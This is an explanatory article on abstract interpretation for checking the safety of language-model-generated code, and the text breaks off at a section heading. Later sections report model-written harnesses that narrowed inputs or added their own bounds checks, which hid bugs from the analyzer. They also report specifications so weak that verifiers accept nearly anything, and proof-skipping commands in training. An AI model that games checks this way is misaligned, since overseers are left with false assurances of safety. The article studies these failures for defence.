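# Verifying the safety of AI-generated programs with abstract interpretation over numerical domains

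## What it means to check every execution of a program

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical method for proving facts about what a program can do without running it. An analyzer reads the program's text and computes a set large enough to contain every situation the program can get into. If nothing in that set is dangerous, the program is safe whatever its inputs and however long it runs, provided that the analyzer models the programming language and the machine correctly. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the method in Grenoble in the mid-1970s. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, date its first written account to an internal report of September 1975, and its mature form to the paper that the Cousots presented at a conference in Los Angeles in January 1977.

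Abstract interpretation has mostly been used on programs that people wrote. After a software failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a French team used an early analyzer of this kind to study the bug, and in the 2000s Airbus applied a later one, Astrée, to its C code. The mathematics doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, so the method also applies to code from a language model, but there is little published evidence of how well it works on such code.

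### States, rules and executions

Suppose someone asks a language model for a controller that moves water, one litre at a time, between a reservoir and a tank. The model might write this:

```
r, t = 10, 0
while True:
    command = read_command()
    if command == "pump" and r >= 1:
        r, t = r - 1, t + 1
    elif command == "return" and t >= 1:
        r, t = r + 1, t - 1
```

The reservoir holds r litres and the tank holds t litres. The program has two rules, each made up of a condition and an update that the program makes when the condition holds. The pump rule requires r ≥ 1, and it lowers r by 1 and raises t by 1. The return rule requires t ≥ 1, and it lowers t by 1 and raises r by 1. An operator's commands decide which rule applies. Nobody can predict those commands, so a proof has to cover every possible sequence of them.

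A state consists of the values of all the program's variables at one moment, together with the program's current place in the code. For the tank program we only need to look at the top of the loop, so a state is just a pair (r, t). The pair can leave out the command because the program overwrites it before each use. An execution is a sequence of states that begins in an allowed starting state and moves from each state to the next by one rule, for example (10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2), (9, 1). *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) describes programs in general this way, as a set of states plus a relation that pairs each state with the states that can come directly after it. Loops, branches and assignments can all be expressed as such pairs.

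The reachable states are those that some execution can arrive at. The tank program has eleven:

(10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3), (6, 4), (5, 5), (4, 6), (3, 7), (2, 8), (1, 9), (0, 10)

A safety property requires that the program never enter certain states, which together form the unsafe region. If the tank can hold at most ten litres, the unsafe region contains every state with t > 10. None of the eleven pairs lies there, so the program satisfies this property. The requirement may be an assertion that a person writes in the code, or it may come with the programming language. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives the absence of arithmetic overflow as an example of a requirement that comes with the language. A requirement that something eventually happen, such as the tank filling up, is not a safety property, and a list of reachable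 states is not enough to decide whether it holds.

### Why tests miss rare rules

Programmers usually look for unsafe behaviour by testing. A test runs the program once on chosen inputs and examines the states it passes through. Suppose the model had added a third rule to the controller, which raises t by 5 on the command "flush" if t = 7. The program could then go from (3, 7) to (3, 12), and the tank would overflow. A tester who never sends "flush" when the tank holds seven litres would see only the eleven harmless states, and every test would pass.

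For random tests, we can calculate how likely this is. If a single run triggers the rule with probability p, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) bases a study of generated programs on this formula. In one of its simulated systems, the rarest setting had p = 0.0024, or about one run in 400. A hundred random runs would then all miss the rule 79 percent of the time, and a thousand would all miss it 9 percent of the time. More runs lower this probability, but it never reaches zero while p is below 1. If every run misses the rule, the results are the same whether the rule is harmful, harmless or absent.

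The programs in that study were small simulators. A language model wrote each one from a description of a physical system and a sample of its recorded behaviour, and the code passed if it reproduced the sample. A planner then chose actions by first trying them out in the simulator. In the simplest case, the system was a cart on a line with a wall in its way, and the description left out the wall. Whenever the sampled runs had not touched the wall, the model wrote a simulator without one, the simulator passed, and the planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there, trying to collect a reward on the far side. When the samples included a collision, GPT-5.x wrote the missing rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts on this system and a similar one with a pendulum. When the hidden obstacle was a region of a plane instead of a point on a line, none of 156 attempts recovered it, even with contacts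 in the sample.

These are three toy systems, and the fault was a missing rule, whereas the flush rule is an extra one. The arithmetic for missing the fault is the same in both cases. For the cart, Aguilar Martín worked out where in the state space passing the test ruled out an error as large as the missing wall, assuming the simulator's output does not change too abruptly. Only 1.9 percent of the planner's later queries to the simulator fell in that region.

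Checking every execution matters more for generated code, for two reasons. A language model can write code faster than people can read it, so careful review, which might catch a strange condition like t = 7, covers a smaller share of the code in use, and more depends on tests. The model that wrote the program may well write its tests too, and a case missing from the program may also be missing from the tests. The formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If a program was developed from N sampled runs and an independent tester checks it on N fresh ones, both samples miss the rule with probability (1 − p)^(2N). If the tester reuses the old sample, the probability stays at (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.0024 and N = 1000, independence lowers it from 9 percent to 0.8 percent. Tests by an author who overlooks the same cases as the program are probably closer to the reused sample, though how close is a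 guess.

### The reachable states as a least fixed point

To cover every execution one needs a description of the reachable states that does not go run by run. Write I for the set of starting states, and post(S) for the set of all states that one rule can produce from some state in S. Then define

F(S) = I ∪ post(S)

that is, the starting states plus everything one rule away from S. Applying F again and again, beginning with the empty set, gives for the tank program:

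- after one round, {(10, 0)}
- after two rounds, {(10, 0), (9, 1)}
- after three rounds, {(10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2)}
- after eleven rounds, all eleven reachable states
- after twelve rounds, the same eleven

A set that does not grow when we apply all the rules to it once more is a fixed point. The iteration has found one. Another consists of the same eleven states plus the eight in which the two containers hold seven litres between them, from (7, 0) to (0, 7). Pumping and returning turn seven-litre states into other seven-litre states, so this set of nineteen does not grow either, although the program can never get from ten litres to seven. The reachable states are the least fixed point of F, the one that every other fixed point contains. Urban uses this as the working definition of the reachable states, instead of the one based on executions.

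The larger fixed points are still useful. If a set includes the starting states and no rule leads out of it, then it also contains every state one step from the start, every state two steps away, and so on, so it contains all the reachable states. An analyzer that cannot find the least such set can therefore use a larger one without missing any reachable states.

An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state, and it is inductive if it holds at the start and every rule preserves it. In the tank program, r + t = 10 is inductive because each rule moves a litre from one side to the other. The property t ≤ 10 is also an invariant, but it is not inductive on its own. The state (5, 10) satisfies it, but one stroke of the pump leads to (4, 11), which does not. The program never reaches (5, 10), but t ≤ 10 alone is not enough to show that.

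Eleven rounds were enough for a program with ten litres of water. If another rule let rain add a litre to the reservoir at any time, the set would grow forever. Even finite sets soon become too large to enumerate. Two 32-bit integers have 2^64 possible pairs of values, and a computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years to check them all.

No algorithm can determine exactly which states an arbitrary program can reach. If one could, we could use it to check whether a program reaches its last line, and therefore whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. So no automatic method for answering such a question can always finish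 and always be right for every program.

Rice's theorem, which concerns idealized programs with unlimited memory, implies that every general verification method must give something up. Particular programs can still be verified, and the tank program is an easy case. Miné, following a classification by the Cousots, distinguishes methods by what they give up. Proof assistants are not automatic, because people guide the proof. Model checking is automatic but limited to cases that an algorithm can decide, such as models with finitely many states. Abstract interpretation is automatic and works on the program as it is, but it sometimes returns no verdict on a safe program.

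### Replacing the exact set with a larger one

Urban illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives $90, while the true total is $75.60. A shopper with $100 can tell from the estimate that they have enough money, but a shopper with $80 can't, even though $80 would be enough. Every price must be rounded up, because rounding even one down could make the estimate too low and the conclusion false.

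In program analysis, the counterpart of the rounded prices is an abstract domain, a family of simple sets that a computer can store and combine. Ranges are the simplest example. The abstraction function, α, maps a set of numbers to the smallest range that contains it, so α({0, 2}) = [0, 2]. The concretization function, γ, maps a range to the set of values it represents, so γ([0, 2]) = {0, 1, 2}. This result includes 1, which was not in the original set. For the tank program, abstracting the eleven reachable states with one range per variable gives r in [0, 10] and t in [0, 10]. The concretization of these ranges has 11 × 11 = 121 states, 110 of which the program can never enter.

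Such a set is an over-approximation: it contains all the reachable states and possibly others. Write R for the set of reachable states and a for the abstract set that the analyzer returns. The result is sound if

R ⊆ γ(a)

which means that every reachable state is among the states that a stands for. An analysis is sound if its results always meet this condition. Let U be the unsafe region. The proof of safety then takes three lines:

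1. R ⊆ γ(a), because the analysis is sound.
2. γ(a) ∩ U = ∅, because the analyzer has compared the two sets and found no state in common.
3. Therefore R ∩ U ⊆ γ(a) ∩ U = ∅, and no reachable state is unsafe.

The 110 surplus states do not invalidate this argument. They matter only if some of them fall inside U, in which case line 2 fails and the analyzer raises an alarm that may be false. A single missing state is far worse, because line 1 then fails and the analyzer may appear to prove an unsafe program safe.

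Very coarse domains can already prove something about infinitely many executions. The University of Pennsylvania's *Program Abstractions*, a teaching text, works through a program that starts with an arbitrary whole number x. If x is zero, the program adds 1; if x is positive, it multiplies by 20; if x is negative, it multiplies by −10. An analyzer that keeps only the sign of x goes through the three cases, gets "positive" each time, and has thereby proved that x > 0 at the end for every possible input. (The proof assumes integers of unlimited size. On a machine where large products wrap around to negative values, it would not hold.)

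But signs alone cannot prove some simple properties. Miné analyzes a short hand-written function that finds the remainder of A divided by B. It sets R to A, then subtracts B from R as long as R ≥ B. With A = 10 and B = 3, R takes the values 10, 7, 4 and 1. R never becomes negative, but sign arithmetic cannot prove this, because subtracting one non-negative number from another can give either sign. The proof needs the loop condition R ≥ B, which compares two variables, and a domain that stores only one sign for each variable cannot represent it.

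The tank program has the same problem with ranges. The box of 121 states is a sound description of the reachable states, and it does not overlap the unsafe region t > 10. But we know the box is sound only from the full list of reachable states, which an analyzer does not have. The analyzer has to confirm the box by checking that the rules never lead out of it, and this check fails because the box contains (10, 10), from which the pump rule leads to (9, 11), outside the box and inside the unsafe region.

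A year after the Los Angeles paper, *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) supplied the missing method for finding relations between variables. Its analysis uses convex polyhedra, which are sets described by a finite list of linear inequalities between the variables. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella explain in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* that the analysis translates each program operation into an operation on polyhedra, takes measures to ensure that the computation stops, and produces linear relations that hold in every execution, for every input. They add that the approach saw little development until the early 1990s because efficient, publicly available software was lacking. In the tank program, the relation to find is r + t = 10. It excludes (10, 10) and, together with r ≥ 0, ensures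 that t never exceeds 10.

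## Stating the unsafe region and the assumptions

The relation r + t = 10 holds because the program starts with ten litres and because nobody adds any later. The first fact is in the code. The second is a fact about the place where the tank stands, and no analyzer can find it by reading the program. So before the analysis starts, someone has to write down what the analyzer may take for granted and which states count as unsafe. For the tank program this comes to four lines:

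- starting states: r = 10 and t = 0
- inputs: any command, in any order, for any length of time
- environment: between steps, no water enters or leaves either container
- unsafe region: t ≥ 11, which for whole litres is the same as t > 10

The query is whether the program can reach a state that satisfies the fourth line, given the first three. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws the unsafe states as a "forbidden zone" that no execution may enter in any possible environment, which in practice means any environment the written assumptions allow.

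The query needs a separate constraint relating each sensor reading to the quantity it measures. Suppose the tank gets its water from the mains instead of the reservoir, and the program pumps in a litre whenever the gauge reading g is at most 9. If g always equals t, the tank never holds more than ten litres. If the gauge can be wrong by a litre either way, the constraint is t − 1 ≤ g ≤ t + 1. This allows t = 10 and g = 9, in which case the program pumps in an eleventh litre. To prevent this, the program would have to stop pumping at readings above 8. The code is the same with either gauge, so only someone who knows the gauge can choose the right constraint.

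The query needs extra rules for whatever the environment can do between steps. For example, if r and t are measured levels and rain can fall into the reservoir, the query needs a rule that raises r by 1 at any time. With that rule, the states (11, 0) and then (0, 11) become reachable, and the verdict changes.

### Regions in several pieces

The numerical domains in this field mostly store lists of constraints that all hold at once. An unsafe region is often a choice between several such lists. If the reservoir level must also never become negative, the region is U₁ ∪ U₂, where U₁ is t ≥ 11 and U₂ is r ≤ −1. For an abstract set a,

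γ(a) ∩ (U₁ ∪ U₂) = (γ(a) ∩ U₁) ∪ (γ(a) ∩ U₂)

and the left side is empty exactly when both parts on the right are. The analyzer can therefore check one piece at a time. If it has found r + t = 10 and r ≥ 0, the two together rule out U₁, and r ≥ 0 alone rules out U₂. If one check fails, the alarm also identifies the piece.

People can make mistakes when they turn a requirement into an unsafe region, because negation swaps "and" with "or". For example, if a pressure p must stay between 2 and 5 while a valve is open (v = 1), the unsafe region has two pieces, one with v = 1 and p < 2, the other with v = 1 and p > 5. Putting all three constraints into one piece would require p to be below 2 and above 5 at the same time. No state satisfies that, so every program would pass the check.

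### Which requirements fit

Bounds on a variable fit this form directly. Many errors defined by the programming language also fit, because a state includes the location in the code. Division by zero is the region where the program is about to execute a given division and the divisor d is 0. For a line that adds two 32-bit integers x and y, overflow is the region just before that line where the true sum x + y is at least 2^31 or at most −2^31 − 1.

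We can also state a budget as an unsafe region if we add a variable to the program. To require that the pump make at most 1,000 strokes, we can add a variable n that starts at 0 and rises by 1 in the pump rule, and declare n ≥ 1001 unsafe. The program never reads n, so its behaviour stays the same. A similar variable can record whether a self-test has run, so that "never pump before the self-test" can be stated as an unsafe region too.

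As noted earlier, progress requirements cannot be stated as an unsafe region. They are still specifications, and Cousot (2021), in *Abstract interpretation*, lists "all executions are finite" beside "no runtime errors" as examples. A controller that ignored every command would never overflow the tank, and a later section describes a generated steel controller that is safe but stalls. The larger set that an analyzer computes cannot establish progress either, because it may contain the full tank, (0, 10), even if no execution ever fills the tank.

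The usual way to prove termination is to find a quantity that decreases in every round and cannot decrease forever. In Miné's function for the remainder of A divided by B, that quantity is R, and if A ≥ 0 and B ≥ 1, there can be at most A rounds. If B = 0, the loop runs forever while R stays non-negative, so the safety property holds even though the function never returns. Reachability analysis can prove one part of the termination argument, the invariant B ≥ 1. It can also check a deadline, such as "finished within 1,000 rounds", with a counter like n, but that counter would not detect a program that hangs inside a single round.

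Some requirements compare two runs of a program. For example, a dose calculator should never give a heavier patient a smaller dose. A state holds the values of only one run, so no region of states can express this requirement. The analysis can instead cover a program made of two copies of the calculator with separate variables. The starting states are those where the weights satisfy w₁ ≤ w₂, and the unsafe region is where the doses satisfy d₁ > d₂ after both copies have finished. Proving that this region is unreachable generally requires a domain that can relate variables across the copies, because separate ranges for d₁ and d₂ will overlap in all but trivial cases.

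### A correct proof about the wrong program

If a query's assumptions allow inputs that never occur, the analyzer may raise a false alarm, which wastes time. The analyzer can also return "safe" for a program that fails in use if the assumptions leave out inputs that do occur. Its proof is then correct, but only for the inputs the assumptions allow.

In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an example from the FaithformBench benchmark in *The proof is in the spec*. A language model had to translate a deliberately false statement into a formal theorem: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no cases to cover and a proof checker accepts it. The same happens in a safety query that requires the starting states to satisfy both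 r = 10 and r ≤ 5. The set I is empty, so the least fixed point is also empty and intersects no unsafe region.

Experts make such mistakes as well. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined human-written C code that Amazon Web Services had already verified and found errors in the specifications. In one case, the proof had replaced a function that deletes a table entry with a short stand-in, which was wrong and hid an error in the specification. The coverage check, which reports the lines that a proof exercises, had missed another bug that may have been there for years.

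### EVIDENT: a model writes the context, an analyzer decides

Writing assumptions by hand for every function in a large program is slow. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write them, but not to decide whether an error can occur. Their system, EVIDENT, starts from warnings that two bug detectors raised about device drivers in Android's Linux kernel. Most of these warnings are false, but discarding one safely requires knowing that no execution triggers the error, and a precise analysis of the whole kernel would be impractical. For each warning, the model therefore writes a harness, a small C program that builds the data structures the driver needs and then calls the driver's own code. Eva, the abstract interpreter in the Frama-C platform for C programs, analyzes the harness. EVIDENT discards the warning only if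 Eva rules out the error and the harness passes certain checks.

One audio driver shows why the harness matters. The driver has an array of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. It reads a count from the user, returns an error if the count exceeds 16, copies the count into a variable n, and writes to entries 1 to n − 1. That looks fine, and both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers overlooked the bug. But the count is a 64-bit integer, while n has only 32 bits. The value −(2^32 − 17), which is −4,294,967,279, is less than 16 and passes the guard. The copy keeps the value only up to multiples of 2^32, and

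−4,294,967,279 + 4,294,967,296 = 17

so n becomes 17 and the loop writes to entry 16, beyond the end of the array.

A model writing a harness for this driver might well limit the count to the sensible range from 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness stays within the array, but only for those counts. EVIDENT therefore requires every relevant number that the harness supplies to keep the full range of its C type. The model still chooses where inputs enter and how far up the call chain the harness begins. It also sets up concrete pointers and objects, because the driver needs valid ones. Starting later in the call chain skips checks made by earlier functions and so admits inputs that the real kernel would reject. This can leave a false alarm unresolved but cannot hide a bug.

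A harness can obey this rule at first and still hide the bug from Eva. In one harness, the model created an index with its full range but then added its own bounds test before calling the driver. EVIDENT catches this by comparing each input's range just after creation with its range on entry to the driver. Another harness contained an object with the wrong memory layout. Eva found an invalid access early on, had no states left to analyze, and so reported nothing at the suspicious line. EVIDENT therefore also checks that Eva reached that line. The last check looks for gaps in the route that the original detector reported, where Eva cannot reach one point but reaches a later one. This happened when a model left a function pointer empty and the driver took a fallback path. If a harness fails a check, the model can try to repair it. If the repair fails, the warning stays on the list.

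These checks catch particular mistakes but don't prove that the harness permits everything the kernel permits. For example, a harness that forced two inputs to be equal could pass. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is not trying to evade the checks. The route check confirms that each point is reachable, but not that a single execution visits them all in order.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 warnings, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In both, the language model makes the final decision. The table gives the results with GPT-5.5, including those for three weakened versions of EVIDENT.

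| Method | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT, model picks input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, full input ranges, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

With three other models, EVIDENT discarded between 78 and 98 false alarms and again no bugs, while BugLens discarded between 4 and 17 bugs. In the GPT-5.5 comparison, EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy, at 71 percent, against 73 to 76.5 percent for BugLens and Codex. But accuracy weights a remaining false alarm and a discarded bug equally, and discarding a bug is far worse for a safety argument.

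The weakened versions suggest that most of the protection comes from the full-range rule. Without it, the system missed nine bugs that the full version caught, eight of them because the model had given an input too narrow a range. When GPT-5.5 was given back the final decision, along with Eva's results, it missed four, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about C integers.

The drawback is a longer list of warnings. With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. Eva was not precise enough in 22 of these. In 21, the stand-ins for called functions left out facts that the real functions guarantee, and in 9, the harness skipped a check made by a caller. Some cases had more than one cause. Each warning took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents in model usage.

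Even if the 40 bugs were a random sample, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7 percent. The sample wasn't random, because 39 of the bugs came from one detector and two groups of drivers. The researchers had also debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though they used harnesses from a different model and finalized the checks before the final test. People wrote the drivers, and only the harnesses were generated. If one model wrote both the program and the harness, the two could share a mistake, just as a program and its tests can, and a rule that takes the range from the declared type would matter more.

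### Specifications that demand almost nothing

In EVIDENT, a detector identified the specific error to look for. But when a language model writes both the requirement and the code, the unsafe region may be too small or missing.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, looked for this problem in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can state what the code must deliver in an "ensures" clause, and the verifier tries to prove that the code delivers it. Dafny uses logical deduction rather than abstract interpretation, but the specification can fail in the same way. They rebuilt an earlier system, by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code for translation into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted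 99.1 percent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no ensures clause, 3.4 percent had one that referred to nothing defined in the accompanying specification, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to something defined there. On two other problem sets, that last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

For a program without an ensures clause, Dafny still proves properties such as termination and that each operation is well defined, but it proves nothing general about the answer. The 94.7 percent is therefore more informative than the 1.9 percent, which depends on a formal test that can err in both directions. The test rejects a clause that directly requires the result to equal 2x, though this is a real requirement, and accepts a named condition that is always true. The prompt may also explain much of the gap, since its worked example had no ensures clause and the model may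 have followed it. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage more than the system they rebuilt.

Emergence AI's *VCG*, a code generator that the same researchers use in their paper, had a milder form of the problem. In an internal audit, about 27 percent of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the test. VCG now rejects such components, but a clause can refer to the specification and still require too little. For example, the specification for code that should return the largest number in a list might require only a result of at least 0. Code that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the correct result is 7. As a safety query, the specification classifies only negative results as unsafe.

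On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of VCG's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, translation errors and faulty tests. A second measurement assesses the specifications more directly. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included whether the postcondition rejected wrong answers, so working programs often came with specifications that did not match the task.

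Two other studies support this. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, had three models write conditions for human-written C programs and found that some of the conditions were well formed but trivially true. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of model translations from English into a formal planning language preserved the meaning. Neither result gives an error rate for numerical safety regions, which are usually simpler than a full specification of a program.

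For those regions, the risk depends on where the requirement comes from. The requirements to avoid overflow and division by zero come from the language definition, so a generator cannot weaken them by writing a softer specification. But if the generator writes t ≥ 1100 instead of t ≥ 11, or omits the line, the analyzer will return "safe" for a controller that floods the room.

The remedy is to fix the query outside the generator. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this while training a model to write verified programs. Each task comes with a fixed specification, and before scoring, an audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares the two. The audit also rejects commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. A program that fails the audit receives a penalty even if the verifier has accepted it. In runs with a 35B model,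 audit failures fell to near zero on two tasks and to 0.4 percent of submissions on a third. The comparison confirms only that the specification is unchanged, so someone still has to make sure the original is correct.

### Checklist for reviewing a specification

- Find out who wrote the unsafe region. If the generator did, derive it again from the requirement without looking at the code.
- Pick a state that is obviously bad, such as (0, 11), and check by hand that the region contains it. Do this for each piece.
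- Declare every state unsafe and run the analyzer. If it still returns "safe", the assumptions contradict each other or the analysis never reached the code.
- Wherever an input has a narrower range than its declared type, ask for the line of code or the data sheet that justifies it.
- List everything that can change a variable between steps, including other programs, people and a restart.
- Check that each stand-in for a missing function allows every result the real function can return.
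- Plant a fault, such as the flush rule, and confirm that the analyzer raises an alarm.
- Put requirements about progress, or about pairs of runs, on a separate list with the name of whoever will check them.

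## Lifting the program's rules into abstract operations

Before the analysis can start on a query about states, such as "can t reach 11?", a translator has to break the generated program's text into steps and replace each step with a transfer function, an operation that works on a whole abstract set at once. For the tank program, one transfer function applies the pumping step to every state in a box or polyhedron, and another applies the step that returns water.

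### From text to rules

A parser splits the text into statements, as it would for a compiler. From these the translator builds a control-flow graph. Its nodes are places in the code, and its arrows carry the conditions and assignments that lead from one place to the next. If place 1 is the start of the tank program, place 2 the top of the loop and place 3 the point just after a command arrives, the arrows are:

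```
1 -> 2   r := 10, t := 0
2 -> 3   command := any value
3 -> 2   if command = "pump" and r >= 1:     r := r - 1, t := t + 1
3 -> 2   if command = "return" and t >= 1:   r := r + 1, t := t - 1
3 -> 2   if neither rule applies:            no change
```

The states possible at a place are the union of what the incoming arrows deliver. If X is the set at place 2, leaving out the command, then

X = {(10, 0)} ∪ pump(X) ∪ return(X) ∪ X

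The last term stands for commands that change nothing, so it adds no states, and the smallest solution is still the set of eleven reachable states. Miné shows how to derive one such equation for every place in a program directly from the program's syntax.

A translator can make mistakes even on a program this small. Python computes both right-hand sides of `r, t = r - 1, t + 1` before it assigns either. Splitting the line into two assignments is harmless because neither side uses the other variable. But splitting the swap `r, t = t, r` would give both variables the old value of t, so it needs a temporary variable. The `elif` branch runs only if the first condition failed. If that condition had been r ≥ 1 alone, the return rule would also require r ≤ 0. In the actual program, the condition can also fail because of the command, so the translator must not add any constraint on r.

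The commands are strings, which a numerical domain cannot store. The translator can drop the comparisons with "pump" and "return" and let either rule apply whenever its numerical condition holds. This may add states in general, but it adds none here because the operator can send any command at any time.

### What a transfer function must guarantee

Let f be the effect of a step on sets of states, and g the transfer function that replaces it. Then g is sound if, for every abstract set a,

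f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a))

If we run the step on every state that a represents, the results must all lie in the set that g returns. Sound functions can be chained, and the chain is sound for the combined step. The designer of an analyzer therefore proves the condition once for each kind of statement, not for each program. The proof depends on f describing the programming language correctly. If the language behaves differently from f, as in the swap example, the verdict may be wrong.

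A sound function may return far more than it needs to. Suppose the step doubles x, and the analyzer knows that x is 0 or 1. The range (−∞, ∞) is a sound answer, but it says nothing. The best range is [0, 2], which still isn't exact, since it includes 1. In general, the best transfer function is

α(f(γ(a)))

which unpacks the abstract set, runs the step on every state, and finds the smallest abstract set around the results. But as Zuo, Yao and Ren (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Best Inductive Loop Invariant Synthesis for Bit-Vector Relations*, point out, this definition is not an algorithm, and computing the best function can be very expensive. In some domains it doesn't exist. No polygon is the smallest one around a disc, for example, because a polygon with more sides can always fit more closely.

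Even the best functions can lose precision when the analyzer chains them. Miné gives an example in which the program doubles x and then continues only if x ≤ 1. If x is a whole number in [0, 1], doubling gives the interval [0, 2], and the condition cuts this to [0, 1]. The only possible result is 0, because doubling a whole number cannot produce 1. But the interval [0, 2] includes 1, and the second step has no information with which to exclude it.

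### The five basic operations

Most numerical code reduces to five operations. The table gives their formulas, with [a, b] as the current range of x.

| Operation | With ranges | With linear constraints | What soundness requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition x ≤ k | x gets [a, min(b, k)]; no states remain if a > k | add x ≤ k to the list | keep every state that meets the condition |
| Linear assignment | add and subtract the bounds, e.g. [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | substitute the old value of x in every constraint | include the result for every earlier state |
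| Unknown value between c and d | x gets [c, d] | forget x, then add c ≤ x ≤ d | c and d enclose every value that can occur |
| Forgetting x | x gets (−∞, ∞) | eliminate x from the constraints | allow every value of x and leave the other variables as they were |
| Join of two branches | [a, b] and [c, d] give [min(a, c), max(b, d)] | take the smallest polyhedron around both | contain all states of both branches |

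A condition on several variables can tighten the range of each. In an example of Miné's, X lies in [0, 10], Y in [2, 10] and Z in [3, 5], and the program tests whether X + Y − Z ≤ 0. If the test is true, X + Y is at most 5, since Z is at most 5. Then X is at most 3, since Y is at least 2, and Y is at most 5, since X is at least 0.

When a linear assignment computes a variable's new value from its old one, the analyzer solves for the old value and substitutes the result into every constraint. After r := r − 1, the old value of r equals the new value plus 1, so the analyzer replaces r with r + 1, and r + t = 10 becomes r + t = 9. If the new value does not depend on the old one, as in r := t, the analyzer eliminates r from the existing constraints and then adds r = t. Range arithmetic needs no substitution, but it treats two occurrences of a variable as unrelated, so with x in [0, 1] it puts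 x − x in [−1, 1].

To forget a variable, the analyzer should first derive what the constraints that mention it imply about the other variables, then delete them. Suppose the analyzer knows that r + t = 10 and t ≤ 4, and t then receives an unknown value. Deleting both constraints immediately would be sound, but it would lose the fact that r ≥ 6, which they imply and which is still true. For inequalities, Fourier–Motzkin elimination derives these consequences by pairing every upper bound on the variable with every lower bound, and keeps the resulting constraints.

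Joins can add states that neither branch contains. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sign domain that has elements for the negative numbers and the positive numbers, but none for "not zero". The smallest element containing both is the set of all integers, so joining a branch where x is negative with one where x is positive adds 0. If the program then computes x := x·x, the analyzer can no longer prove that x is positive. It could have proved this by squaring x in each branch before joining, since both results would be positive. Delaying joins can therefore make an analysis more precise, but the number of cases may double with every branch.

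### One step of the tank program

The tank rules can now be lifted by combining entries of the table. Suppose r lies in [a, b] and t in [c, d]. If b ≥ 1, the pump rule gives

r in [max(a, 1) − 1, b − 1] and t in [c + 1, d + 1]

and if b < 1 it gives no states, because the pump cannot run. The return rule does the same with r and t exchanged.

With linear constraints, the pump rule adds r ≥ 1, then replaces r with r + 1 and t with t − 1. A constraint pr + qt ≤ k, where p, q and k are constants, becomes

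pr + qt ≤ k − p + q

For the return rule, the new bound is k + p − q. If p = q, neither rule changes the bound. Both r + t ≤ 10 and r + t ≥ 10 have p = q, so neither rule can break r + t = 10.

Now take the starting state through one pump step, using ranges. At the start r is in [10, 10] and t in [0, 0], and after the step r is in [9, 9] and t in [1, 1]. Nothing has been lost so far. The return rule contributes no states because t is 0. But the program can now be at the top of the loop with either pair of values, so the analyzer joins them and gets r in [9, 10] and t in [0, 1]. This box contains four states:

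(10, 0), (9, 1), (9, 0), (10, 1)

The last two states, (9, 0) and (10, 1), are impossible. The first is a litre short, which doesn't affect this query. The second has a litre too many, so ten more strokes of the pump lead to (0, 11), where the tank overflows. The join discarded the fact that r is 10 only when t is 0.

The constraint r + t = 10 prevents this. Both the starting state and the state after the pump step satisfy it. The smallest polyhedron containing the two states is the line segment between them, which the analyzer stores as r + t = 10 and 9 ≤ r ≤ 10. The only whole-number states on the segment are (10, 0) and (9, 1).

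The join computes the relation, so nobody has to supply it. Similarly, Miné joins the points (1, 10) and (2, 12) and obtains y = 2x + 8. But the join has to use what the constraints imply as well as what they state. The lists "r = 10, t = 0" and "r = 9, t = 1" have no entry in common, and a join that only loosened each entry to cover the corresponding one in the other list would return the box again.

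### When a sound function is too weak

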